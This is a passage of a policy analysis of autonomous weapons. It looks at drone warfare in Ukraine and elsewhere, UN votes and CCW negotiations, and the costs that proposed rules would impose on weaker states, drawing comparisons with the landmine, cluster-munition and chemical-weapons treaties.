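The stronger side can usually build more factories. CSIS (2025) found that Russian launches of Shahed drones rose sharply from September 2024. Russia has also moved to cheaper weapons. The Lancet attack drone costs around $50,000, while the Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood, started at about $300. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya can home in on a target if it loses its signal. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and only 400 Lancets. The US military is also buying strike drones, and ordered another 1,320 from a Ukrainian company in October 2026 (Safronov, *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones*, 2026).

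Ukraine still gains from the weapon after Russia adopts it, because Ukraine would otherwise face Russian aircraft and shells with nothing comparable. But the gain shrinks as the stronger side catches up. Autonomy replaces soldiers, whom Ukraine lacks, with machines. If soldiers become less important, though, industrial output could decide the war, and Ukraine may lose some of its gain. Russia's plans call for 130,000 larger drones a year and a million drone specialists by 2030.

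### Rebels

An armed group can use a $300 plywood drone as easily as a small army can. Myanmar's rebels dropped bombs from drones as they overran army posts in late 2023, and the army later responded with more drones and jammers. Syrian rebels used small attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Few of these weapons guided themselves. Self-guidance could matter more to rebels than to states, because it helps drones withstand jamming, one of the cheapest defences a poor government has, and because a guidance module the size of a bar of soap is easy to smuggle.

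A weak government with a hostile neighbour and an insurgency at home has reasons both to want autonomous weapons and to fear them. A treaty would not bind the rebels directly, though it might make their suppliers more careful. This may partly explain why governments in civil wars are slightly more willing to support limits on conventional weapons. But the software for autonomous weapons is already free and the chips are in ordinary electronics, so even a strict export rule would probably slow rebels only a little.

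### Which types help most

The answer varies so much by type that a single verdict on autonomous weapons would be misleading.

| Weapon | Who gains most | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone that guides itself to a target the pilot chose | A weaker defender that can make or buy thousands | Good, though many of the numbers come from manufacturers and governments |
| Cheap interceptor drone | Whoever is under air attack, rich or poor | Fair |
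| Guided strike drone with a range of 30–200 km | A weaker state whose supplier stays loyal | Fair, from one war and less than a year of heavy use |
| Ground robot that drives itself | Perhaps an army short of soldiers | Very thin |
| Drone that chooses its own targets | Unclear, and Russia may have used one first | Thin |
| AI targeting system | The side with more sensors and data, or with generous allies | Fair |
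| Large uncrewed aircraft | The richer side | Good |

Large aircraft help the weaker side least because they need the most support and make the easiest targets. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, warned that enthusiasts paid too little attention to this vulnerability. They were right about Russia's Orion, a large drone that Ukraine has repeatedly shot down. By August 2025, industry observers thought its manufacturer was heading for bankruptcy. If even Russia cannot use such aircraft freely over Ukraine, a poor state has little reason to buy them for a war against a stronger neighbour.

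It is harder to say which side AI targeting systems help. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian company whose software turns intercepted calls and messages into points on a map, claims that it cuts human labour by 99 per cent, which would greatly help an army with few analysts. But the software needs data, and few other weak states would have as much as Ukraine, which has drones all along the front, commercial satellite images and intelligence from allies.

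## How do weaker states vote and argue on autonomous weapons?

Ukraine's use of drones has given other threatened states a reason to want weapons that guide themselves. If governments act on it, the objections to limits should come from states with stronger enemies. The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, so every member has had several chances to object.

### The General Assembly votes

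Austria led all three resolutions. The 2023 text asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. The 2024 text arranged consultations in New York, outside the CCW. The 2025 text urged the CCW's parties to finish the draft they were working on, "with a view to future negotiations". None of the three started negotiations or limited any state's weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) says the 2024 resolution did not order treaty talks because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them.

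| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine; Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye; China, India; Fiji, Nicaragua |
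| December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

The 2025 names come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In 2026 the resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The previous year's text won 156 votes in the committee.

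Eight states did not vote yes in any of the three General Assembly votes: Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Only Iran and North Korea are clearly weaker than a rival. China and Russia are major powers, Belarus is Russia's ally, and Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are among the best-armed states in their region.

Small and poor states mostly vote for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In the 2024 General Assembly vote, all 51 African states that voted supported the resolution, as did 30 of the 31 that voted from Latin America and the Caribbean, with Nicaragua abstaining. A few African governments have objected in other years (Mali, Niger, Madagascar and South Sudan in 2023, Burundi in 2025), but the votes don't show the pattern we would expect if weaker states always resisted bans. The 2024 resolution also warned that autonomous weapons might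 reach armed groups, a warning that probably appealed to governments fighting rebels.

### What the objectors said

Russia gave the fullest explanation. According to the UN General Assembly's record (2023), its delegate told the First Committee that the CCW was the only proper forum because all the key states took part and it balanced humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence interests". The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, and that Russia opposed any binding treaty or moratorium. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeated the complaint that the resolution undermined the CCW. Russia can veto decisions in the CCW but not in the Assembly, so it would have reason to defend the CCW whether or not it thought itself the weaker side.

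Iran abstained in 2023, saying that the text did not clearly define autonomous weapons, brought in human rights, cited an event that had excluded some states, and extended the CCW group's work beyond the CCW's members. Iran did not mention needing the weapons against a stronger enemy.

Governments were willing to argue publicly that they needed a weapon for defence, and did so about landmines at the same meeting. Cuba said it could not give up mines while American hostility continued, and India referred to the defence needs of states with long borders. Neither India nor Iran made this argument against the resolution on autonomous weapons, although neither voted for it. They may have had few such weapons to defend yet, since self-guided drones were still rare in 2023, even in Ukraine.

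### Russia's neighbours in 2024

The abstentions that best fit the claim came in December 2024 from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Ukraine was using drones to fight a stronger invader and had begun buying guided ones. The other five had armed Ukraine and feared they might be invaded next. Three months before the vote, Lithuania had given notice that it was leaving the cluster munitions treaty.

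But the timing of the votes does not fit well with an explanation based on threat. None of the six abstained or voted against in 2023, when Russia already occupied a fifth of Ukraine. In December 2025 only Poland still abstained. The other five voted yes or did not vote, although Russia had not become less dangerous. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were within weeks of leaving the landmine ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), all five governments that were leaving the ban explained their votes on that year's landmine resolution. Of these, only Poland abstained on autonomous weapons.

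Changes in the resolutions match the abstentions better. The 2024 text created a second forum in New York. The 2025 text only encouraged "further exchanges" and sent the work back to the CCW in Geneva, which disappointed the campaigners (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)). A government that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva might abstain in 2024 but not in 2025.

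These states may want to keep the subject in Geneva for security reasons. Russia would have to consent to any CCW rule, so q is higher there than for a treaty negotiated elsewhere, which Russia would probably not join. The CCW also lets these states veto a text that threatens their drones. This is an inference from their votes, which could have other explanations, such as pressure from EU partners that had voted yes.

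### Does staying out of the landmine ban predict the vote?

In December 2024, 33 UN members were outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which have since joined. The table sorts the 184 votes cast that day by treaty membership and then by whether a state is clearly weaker than a rival, using the same test as before. The test identified 23 weaker states, 22 of which can vote; the other, Palestine, is only an observer. The table also includes the 13 states that have abstained year after year on the landmine resolution.

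| Group in December 2024 | Yes | Abstained | No | Share not voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty | 142 | 9 | 1 | 7% |
| States outside it | 24 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Steady abstainers on landmines | 7 | 4 | 2 | 46% |
| Clearly weaker than a rival | 17 | 4 | 1 | 23% |
| – weaker and outside the treaty | 6 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| – weaker and inside the treaty | 11 | 1 | 0 | 8% |
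| All other states | 149 | 11 | 2 | 8% |

States outside the landmine ban were nearly four times as likely as its members to withhold a yes vote, but three-quarters of them voted yes. Predicting that every state outside the ban will object and every member will vote yes gets 150 of the 184 votes right, while predicting that every state will vote yes gets 166 right. The first prediction misses ten of the 18 objectors because they belonged to the ban at the time. Four of those ten have since left it, and Ukraine claims to have suspended its membership.

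Steady abstention on landmines better predicts how a state votes on autonomous weapons, as one would expect if it reveals a government's real attitude to bans. Nearly half of the 13 states that steadily abstained on landmines did not vote yes, but Cuba, Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea, the United States and Vietnam were among those that did.

States weaker than a rival are roughly three times as likely to object, but the difference depends on very few states. Among the ten weaker states outside the treaty, only India, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, and among the twelve inside it, only Ukraine did. Iran, North Korea and Syria were also friends of Russia, which voted no. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad six days after the 2024 vote, and Syria was not among the objectors in 2025, although it was no better armed against Israel. This single case suggests that friendship with Russia mattered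 more than weakness.

The result changes somewhat if the six NATO members that border Russia also count as weaker. This raises the number of objectors among weaker states to nine of 28, or 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of other states. But Finland and Norway are among the six, and both voted yes.

By December 2025, objecting was less closely linked to military weakness. Seven of the 13 objectors, including China, Russia and the United States, were outside the landmine ban. Only Iran, North Korea and Argentina were clearly weaker than a rival, and Argentina's abstention probably had nothing to do with its dispute with Britain over the Falkland Islands, since it voted with the United States and Israel on several other resolutions that day.

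Weaker states were also well represented among the 31 sponsors of the 2025 resolution. Five of the 23 weaker states (Armenia, Cuba, Moldova, Palestine and the Philippines), or 22 per cent, sponsored it, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. So states with a stronger rival seem a little more likely both to oppose limits and to promote them. The numbers are too small to prove this, but the inequality predicts this kind of split, which could help explain why Risse found almost no average effect of having a rival.

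### Cuba, Pakistan, Egypt and Armenia

Cuba is the most useful case because it takes opposite positions on two weapons while facing the same enemy, the United States. It refuses to give up landmines but sponsors the resolution on autonomous weapons and has called for a binding treaty on them. In the inequality, V is large for Cuba's mines and small for autonomous weapons, while H is larger for autonomous weapons, since Cuba has no hope of matching American ones.

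Cuba has not explicitly said this about autonomous weapons, but it has come close on cyberattacks. In the automatic transcript *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025), its delegate notes that some states are developing offensive capabilities, then asks for legally binding standards. Cuba also rejects the Arms Trade Treaty because it believes the treaty favours states that export arms. It seems to support rules that would bind richer states and oppose ones that would mainly bind Cuba. Fear of a richer rival could explain this pattern, but so could political hostility to the United States.

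Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, after years of American drone strikes on its territory. Its diplomats have since argued that states with autonomous weapons would go to war more readily because their own soldiers would be safe, and that the weapons would upset the balance between regional rivals. In 2023 Pakistan submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument to the CCW's expert group. Only Russia and Austria spoke more often than Pakistan at the group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

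These arguments suit Pakistan, whose rival India has several times its military budget. They also date from long before the votes, so analysts did not invent the motive to fit the result. India has blocked proposals for treaty talks in the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. The CCW could adopt a binding rule only if India accepted it, and Pakistan would then gain the restraint it wants. If India keeps refusing, Pakistan can demand a treaty without giving anything up. But Pakistan increasingly uses armed drones, many of them Chinese or Turkish, so it might become less enthusiastic if a treaty seemed likely to restrict them.

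The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that Egypt's representative, after voting yes, made a moral argument that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, and that humans must remain responsible whatever the weapon. Egypt did not mention a richer neighbour, but it may also want to slow Israel down. Israel is far ahead of it in drones, and for years Egypt has led the General Assembly's resolutions urging Israel to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. We cannot separate the two motives from what Egypt said.

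Armenia may be the clearest case of an outclassed state, though its reasons are not on record. It stayed outside the landmine ban, lost a war in 2020 to an opponent with better drones, and sponsored the 2025 resolution.

### Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean

Weaker states without a dangerous neighbour tend to speak through regional groups. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. The Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration in September 2023, and West African states issued a similar appeal from Freetown in April 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted more than 100 countries that considered a treaty necessary, urgent and achievable by the end of that year.

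At the CCW, the African Group of parties declared its support for a legally binding instrument in March 2026. At the expert group's last session, in early September, the African Group called the draft text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". Brazil made a similar statement on behalf of 47 countries.

Speaking as a group helps governments with few specialist diplomats. The CCW has 128 parties, but Automated Decision Research recorded statements by or for 49 countries at the March session, and 26 countries did most of the talking. Eight of those 26 opposed a binding treaty, a much larger share than in the General Assembly. The states that build the weapons can afford to send technical experts, and they have more to lose from a badly worded clause.

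In *Weaponized Artificial Intelligence & Stagnation in the CCW*, Zafonte (2018) traced the deadlock of that period to the same imbalance. Zafonte divided states into developers, mostly in the global North, and observers, mostly in the South. The working definitions that a UN research institute highlighted all came from the Netherlands, France, Switzerland, the United States and Britain. Observers sometimes confused remotely piloted drones with autonomous ones, which weakened their case.

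Zafonte also argued that poorer countries suffer most from new weapons, citing landmines, cluster munitions and drones. Campaigners have extended this to predict that rich states will test autonomous weapons on people in the global South before anyone uses them elsewhere. Governments that believe this have a strong reason to want a ban, since H is high for them and V is close to zero.

The historical evidence for the argument is strong. American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia came long before drones were common in European wars, and in 2021 UN investigators reported that a Turkish-made drone able to attack by itself had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. The prediction has held up less well. The largest trials so far have taken place in Ukraine, where two European armies are using the weapons on each other. In Sudan, the forces killing civilians with drones are Sudanese, although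 the drones come from foreign suppliers. People in poor countries may therefore have as much to fear from their own governments, neighbours and rebels as from rich states. A treaty could still help them, mostly by making suppliers more careful.

### How much a yes commits a government to

Governments give up very little by voting for these resolutions, so the votes are weak evidence of which governments would accept limits. The United States is the clearest example. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that Washington was pleased to support the resolution, but in the same speech opposed any forum outside the CCW and said it was too early to negotiate a binding treaty. It voted yes again in 2024 while working to keep a negotiating mandate out of the text. In 2025, under a different president, it voted no on a milder text.

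Fewer states support stronger commitments on autonomous weapons. In 2024, 166 states voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on the subject. Automated Decision Research, which is part of the campaign for a treaty and has no reason to undercount, lists 130 states that have ever expressed general support for a binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 states had called for negotiations on the basis of the CCW's draft, and 70 of those were parties to the CCW. A few of the 76 had not said they wanted a binding treaty.

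Some passages of the resolution drew weaker support than the whole. In 2025, the most contested paragraph passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, twice as many as on the full text.

A state can vote for a resolution urging a weapons ban and then never join the ban, as the United States did with landmines. In December 1996 it introduced a resolution urging an international agreement to ban anti-personnel mines, and more than 150 states voted in favor, with none against. A year later 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States has never joined. Many of the other states that voted yes did eventually sign, so for most governments an early yes vote was a fairly good sign that they would accept the ban. It was least reliable for governments that planned to use mines, and the claim that weaker states may resist a ban on autonomous weapons is about governments in a similar position.

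A state's reasons for voting yes may also disappear once a treaty is drafted, because by then its generals will know what their drones can do. Threatened states that buy guided drones on Ukraine's scale will have more to lose from a treaty than when they first voted.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference had to decide what would follow the expert group, whose mandate was ending. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. All seven have joined the landmine ban, and none has a hostile neighbour. By one count, 98 states supported a binding protocol or were open to one, which would be about three-quarters of the CCW's 128 parties.

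The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". "Elaborate" is stronger than "discuss", and the 2028 deadline gives supporters a date to try again, or to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere.

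Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists the United States and Israel among the big arms producers that opposed binding rules. None of the three is weak by world standards, and only Russia can plausibly claim to face a stronger rival, NATO. However, all three are outside the landmine ban, so among states that build advanced weapons, refusing one ban is associated with refusing the other.

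Public reports of the meeting don't show whether weaker states were content with the outcome. Because decisions required consensus, a government that disliked binding rules could stay silent and let Russia object. India and Türkiye are not among the states named as resisting in November, though India had voted against the first Assembly resolution and Türkiye had let the September report through while rejecting it as a basis for a treaty. The weaker states most likely to have relied on Russia in this way are those that had abstained in the Assembly, as Ukraine did in 2024, but their silence is not evidence that they did so.

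### Military AI and the REAIM summits

Rules on AI-enabled weapons might divide states differently. A threatened state could accept a ban on weapons that choose their own targets and still strongly oppose limits on software that helps its gunners find targets, because that software is available now and a human approves each shot.

States have so far voted almost the same way on autonomous weapons as on military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. None of the ten voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons that day either. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained only on autonomous weapons.

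Those three states may have found the military AI text easier to accept because it requires less. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, and the Dutch delegate promised a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint. No government has yet had to decide whether to give up a targeting system.

The objectors' reasons again have more to do with power than weakness. The United States had voted yes in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a year later the United States warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. Russia called the resolution an attempt to spread a Western idea of responsible use and said it exaggerated the risks.

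Iran, which faces two much stronger enemies, came closest to the argument that France made for the submarine in 1921. Its delegate said that every state has a right to develop and use new technologies, which "must not be monopolized by a few countries", and that talk of "responsible" use was selective and restrictive. Cuba and North Korea have made a similar complaint about the arms trade, that the rules protect states that already have the weapons.

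The Dutch and South Korean governments also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding declarations. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration at The Hague in 2023. A similar number, not including China, endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

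The declarations are a poor measure of what weaker states want, because the hosts choose whom to invite and a government may sign to please an ally. Russia was not invited to The Hague, and Iran has objected in the Assembly to texts that cite meetings from which some states were excluded. Still, the A Coruña result is a reason for caution about the Assembly's large majorities. Two months after 167 states voted for more talks on military AI, 50 of the 85 governments that attended the summit in Spain did not sign its non-binding principles.

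## Which rules would weaker states find hardest to accept?

No government has yet had to accept or refuse an actual rule on autonomous weapons. The closest thing to a list of rules is the report that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026, along with the earlier drafts and the additions the ICRC wants. How much a weaker state would have to give up varies greatly from rule to rule, and for some rules it is almost nothing.

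The final report contains fewer rules than the drafts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, describes American and Russian diplomats revising the text for nearly 15 hours on the last day. They removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The final text also omits explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out how a system chose its target. Two of the countries best able to meet these rules had them removed, although some weaker states may have been quietly relieved.

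### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The Mine Ban Treaty made a similar distinction by banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-tank mines, so the states that withdrew from it would face much the same choice again. Against Russia's small infantry attacks, a drone that patrolled a stretch of front and attacked anyone who crossed it would serve the same purpose as a minefield.

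For now, a threatened state would give up little by accepting the ban. A pilot can still pick out a soldier on the screen and let the drone finish the attack, because on the chair's reading of the September text that drone is not an autonomous weapon. Nobody has shown that a drone patrolling alone can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. A government that refused the ban would keep open the option of a weapon it hopes to have in a few years, but it would also leave its rival free to build one.

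The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature could be harder for weaker states to accept, because it would rule out targets such as a delivery van carrying ammunition, which is a lawful target only because of its use. Ukraine's recent success with longer-range drones came largely from strikes on supply vehicles, and an enemy who knew the rule would move more supplies in ordinary vans.

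If the treaty regulated how a weapon is used, Ukraine could still hit the vans by having an operator choose each one. But the September description covers any system *capable* of attacking by itself. If the rule applied to such a system even when an operator approved the strike, Ukraine might no longer be able to use the Hornet drone against many of its targets. Negotiators would have to settle this point before a government like Ukraine's could estimate V, the value it would give up.

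### Predictability, area and time

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also recommends that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, a weapon should stay within a defined perimeter and should not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning in mid-flight.

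Small attack drones already meet most of these limits because their batteries last well under an hour and each drone can strike only once. The limits matter more for aircraft that can circle for a day, uncrewed ships and large swarms, which richer states are more likely to own.

The perimeter rule is harder to follow. A drone can stay inside a boundary only if it can track its position, and armies jam satellite navigation as well as radio links. Drones can navigate by camera instead, but less reliably. The Russian V2U drones that reportedly strayed from their route in May 2025 would probably have broken both the perimeter rule and the ban on unpredictable weapons. Russia's neighbours therefore have a reason to want these rules, if they believe Russia would obey them.

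The September text does not contain the word "predictable", but it keeps part of the idea. According to the UN's transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, the chair said that the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects can be understood.

### Human supervision when the radio fails

A rule requiring human supervision could remove the whole benefit of autonomy. A guided drone that costs $600 and hits 75 per cent of the time costs $800 per hit. Suppose a treaty required the operator to be able to call off the attack until impact, and jammers broke the link in four attacks out of five. If the drone had to abort whenever it lost the link, only 15 per cent of launches would hit and each hit would cost $4,000. An army of novice pilots would pay less per hit with ordinary $500 drones, about $3,300.

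The CCW texts contain nothing so strict. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and for states to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself. A drone with no radio link could therefore comply by using a timer, which costs very little. According to the UN's transcript, Türkiye said that such language doesn't require constant direct control at every phase. Russia wants each state to decide what form control takes. A weaker state that depends on drones working through jamming has the same interest in loose wording as these two much stronger states.

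Drones controlled through a long, thin fibre-optic cable would make a strict rule easier to accept. Both armies in Ukraine fly some of these drones. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but jammers cannot cut the connection, so the operator sees the target until impact.

### Testing, legal review and targeting software

Under the December draft, states should test autonomous weapons, review whether their use would be lawful, and review them again after changes that significantly affect how they find and attack targets. These steps cost more per drone for states that buy fewer drones. If testing and reviewing one design cost $2 million, an army that bought 100,000 drones would pay an extra $20 for each, while an army that bought 2,000 would pay an extra $1,000, more than the price of the drone. Both might have to pay again after a major software update, and the designs used in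 Ukraine change within weeks.

The draft accepted realistic simulations as part of testing. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) argues that simulation alone could miss catastrophic faults in weapons AI, because some self-driving car failures have appeared only in the real world. Cummings wants governments to invest in physical test ranges. This is good engineering advice, but few poor states could afford it alone. Cummings also recommends that countries develop standard evaluation methods together, which would spread the cost.

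A country at war can meet testing requirements more easily because it collects more data in a month than a peacetime army does in years. The requirements would mainly burden states like Armenia, which fear a war but aren't fighting one and would buy a few thousand drones.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the states that have joined it to conduct legal reviews. Sari warns in the EJIL: Talk! post that the broad September description could extend this duty to sensors and software that might feed into an autonomous attack. An army that built its network from commercial cameras and tablets would struggle to list all the parts, let alone review them.

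A requirement that humans check targets suggested by AI would burden stronger states more than weaker ones. IANS cites the Washington Post's report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran. If each check took 15 minutes, checking them all would take about 250 hours, or 31 eight-hour shifts. A small army with 50 targets a day would need fewer than two shifts, and the software would still save it most of the labour of sifting through intercepts and video.

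For a threatened state that relies on cheap drones, the rules rank roughly as follows.

| Rule | Cost to the weaker state | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator able to cancel until impact | Very high | How much the enemy jams, and whether cable is a good enough substitute |
| Only objects military by nature | High for long-range drones | Whether an operator's approval lifts the limit |
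| Testing and repeated review | High for small buyers | Whether states share the cost |
| Ban on targeting people | Low now, perhaps high later | How well drones learn to recognise soldiers |
| Human check of AI-suggested targets | Low | Number of targets per day |
| Ban on unpredictable systems | Low | How much proof the treaty demands |
| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | Low for small drones | Range, and how well the drone navigates without satellites |

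### How a neutral rule can favour the rich

The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, Amended Protocol II, set the same technical standards for everybody. Every anti-personnel mine had to give a detector at least as strong a signal as a single eight-gram piece of iron. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery needed a self-destruct mechanism that failed in no more than one in ten mines within 30 days. They also needed a back-up device, so that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Mines laid by hand needed both devices too, unless soldiers fenced, marked and guarded the minefield.

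Adding a piece of metal to make a mine detectable is cheap, but an electronic timer that makes it self-destruct is a large expense on a mine that costs three dollars. A government could post guards instead, but a weaker army tends to be short of soldiers. The United States already had many self-destructing mines. To win over states with old stocks, the 1996 landmine protocol let governments defer its standards for up to nine years after it took effect in 1998. China, Pakistan and Russia all did so, which suggests that having millions of old mines mattered more than being weak.

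The Convention on Cluster Munitions favoured rich states by exempting weapons with a few heavy submunitions that each find a single target. The German SMArt 155 and Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shells qualify because each releases two submunitions that scan the ground for a vehicle as they fall. Each shell costs many times as much as an ordinary one. Germany, France and Sweden joined the convention and kept these shells, while poor states that joined had to give up their old cluster shells and could rarely afford the exempt ones. The exemption did not suit the United States, the richest state, because its CBU-97 bomb carries ten submunitions that release forty warheads in total, too many to qualify.

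Testing rules for autonomous weapons, like the self-destruct standard, would probably burden weaker states more, since a large arms industry can absorb costs that a small one cannot. Strict supervision rules might do the same, because rich armies can buy jam-resistant satellite links. Weaker states therefore have a reason to resist even rules that sound purely humanitarian. However, in September the United States and Russia helped to remove standards that might have given them this advantage, apparently because they valued their own freedom more than a rule that would burden poorer competitors.

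### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that weaker states will give up a cheap weapon. People called gas the poor man's atomic bomb, yet 193 states have joined the convention, which bans making, holding or using it. As of 2025, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed, and Israel had signed but not ratified. Eight members declared stockpiles, among them Albania, India, Iraq, Libya and Syria as well as Russia and the United States. International inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

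The treaty changed several terms of the inequality. It bound the major powers by the same rules as everyone else, and its inspections raised q, the chance that a ban restrains a rival. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that they had no chemical weapons. Five years later India, by then a party to the treaty, declared a stockpile, which it destroyed under inspection. Pakistan had far more reason to trust the inspectors than India's earlier declaration. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which makes refusing to join expensive for a country with a chemical industry.

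Chemical weapons had little military value. Gas drifts with the wind and does little to soldiers with masks and suits, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Drones, by contrast, are becoming more useful every year, and neither country has shown any wish to limit its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention also hasn't stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

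Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s and has long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stays outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt treats its signature as something to trade for limits on nuclear weapons, whether or not it still has any gas. Its refusal has little to do with whether Israel has chemical weapons. The inequality leaves this out because it compares the value and harm of one weapon at a time. A government could refuse a rule on autonomous weapons in the same way, because its rival has better aircraft or nuclear missiles, though Egypt hasn't done so.

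### Checking a software change

An inspector can test a sample from a chemical plant, but with autonomous weapons, the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one may be a program that a technician can load in minutes. An army could show inspectors drones that wait for an operator's approval, then remove the approval step on the first day of a war.

The September description is a partial answer because it depends on what a system can do. Inspectors could look for a camera and a computer without knowing how the army planned to use them. But nearly every guided drone has both, so a rule that is easier to check would also take more weapons away from a weaker state. A narrower rule about use would leave it more weapons but give it less assurance that its rival was complying.

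Some violations leave physical evidence. A rule requiring a working radio link would be fairly easy to check from wreckage, as the V2Us that Ukraine recovered showed. Traceability would also have helped, since a stored record could show whether a human approved a strike, though the attacker would control that record.

Poor verification would not put off every weaker state equally. In the earlier invented example, the outclassed state might accept rules that nobody can check well, because it would take even a small chance of restraining its rival, while the exposed state might reject them. A state might also sign for the less respectable reason that it could easily go back on its commitment. Finland would need years and factories to replace the million mines it destroyed, but a state that switched off a program could switch it back on. Its rival could do the same, so both would risk little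 by joining.

### Ways to lower resistance

Exempting weapons used to defend against vehicles and munitions would let a threatened state keep its most useful weapons. Interceptors that only destroy drones already seem to fall outside the September description, and the ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks. The objection is that an anti-tank drone works just as well for the invader, and new software could turn it against people. Governments would also argue over what counts as defensive, as they did over submarines.

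A delay before the rules apply would give armies time to find substitutes, as the nine-year deferral did for mines. But drone technology changes quickly, so a rule deferred that long might be obsolete before it took effect, and states would have a strong incentive to buy as many drones as possible in the meantime.

Rich treaty members could share test ranges, legal advice and recognition software that has already passed review, which would reduce the costs that make neutral rules harder on weaker states. But software that is better at avoiding civilians is usually better at finding soldiers, so suppliers would offer it mainly to friendly states. Developing countries have complained for decades that exporting countries' separate controls undercut the Chemical Weapons Convention's promise of easier trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

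Alliance guarantees reduce a state's need for any particular weapon. To persuade weaker states to accept a ban, the guarantees would have to be more convincing than the assurances Ukraine received in 1994, and Finland left the landmine ban even though it was a full NATO member. Pakistan and Armenia are unlikely to be offered such guarantees.

A treaty could also wait to take effect until named major powers had joined, which would protect a small state from disarming alone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states and has never entered into force. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would let Russia or the United States block it, a power that the treaty's supporters wanted to escape.

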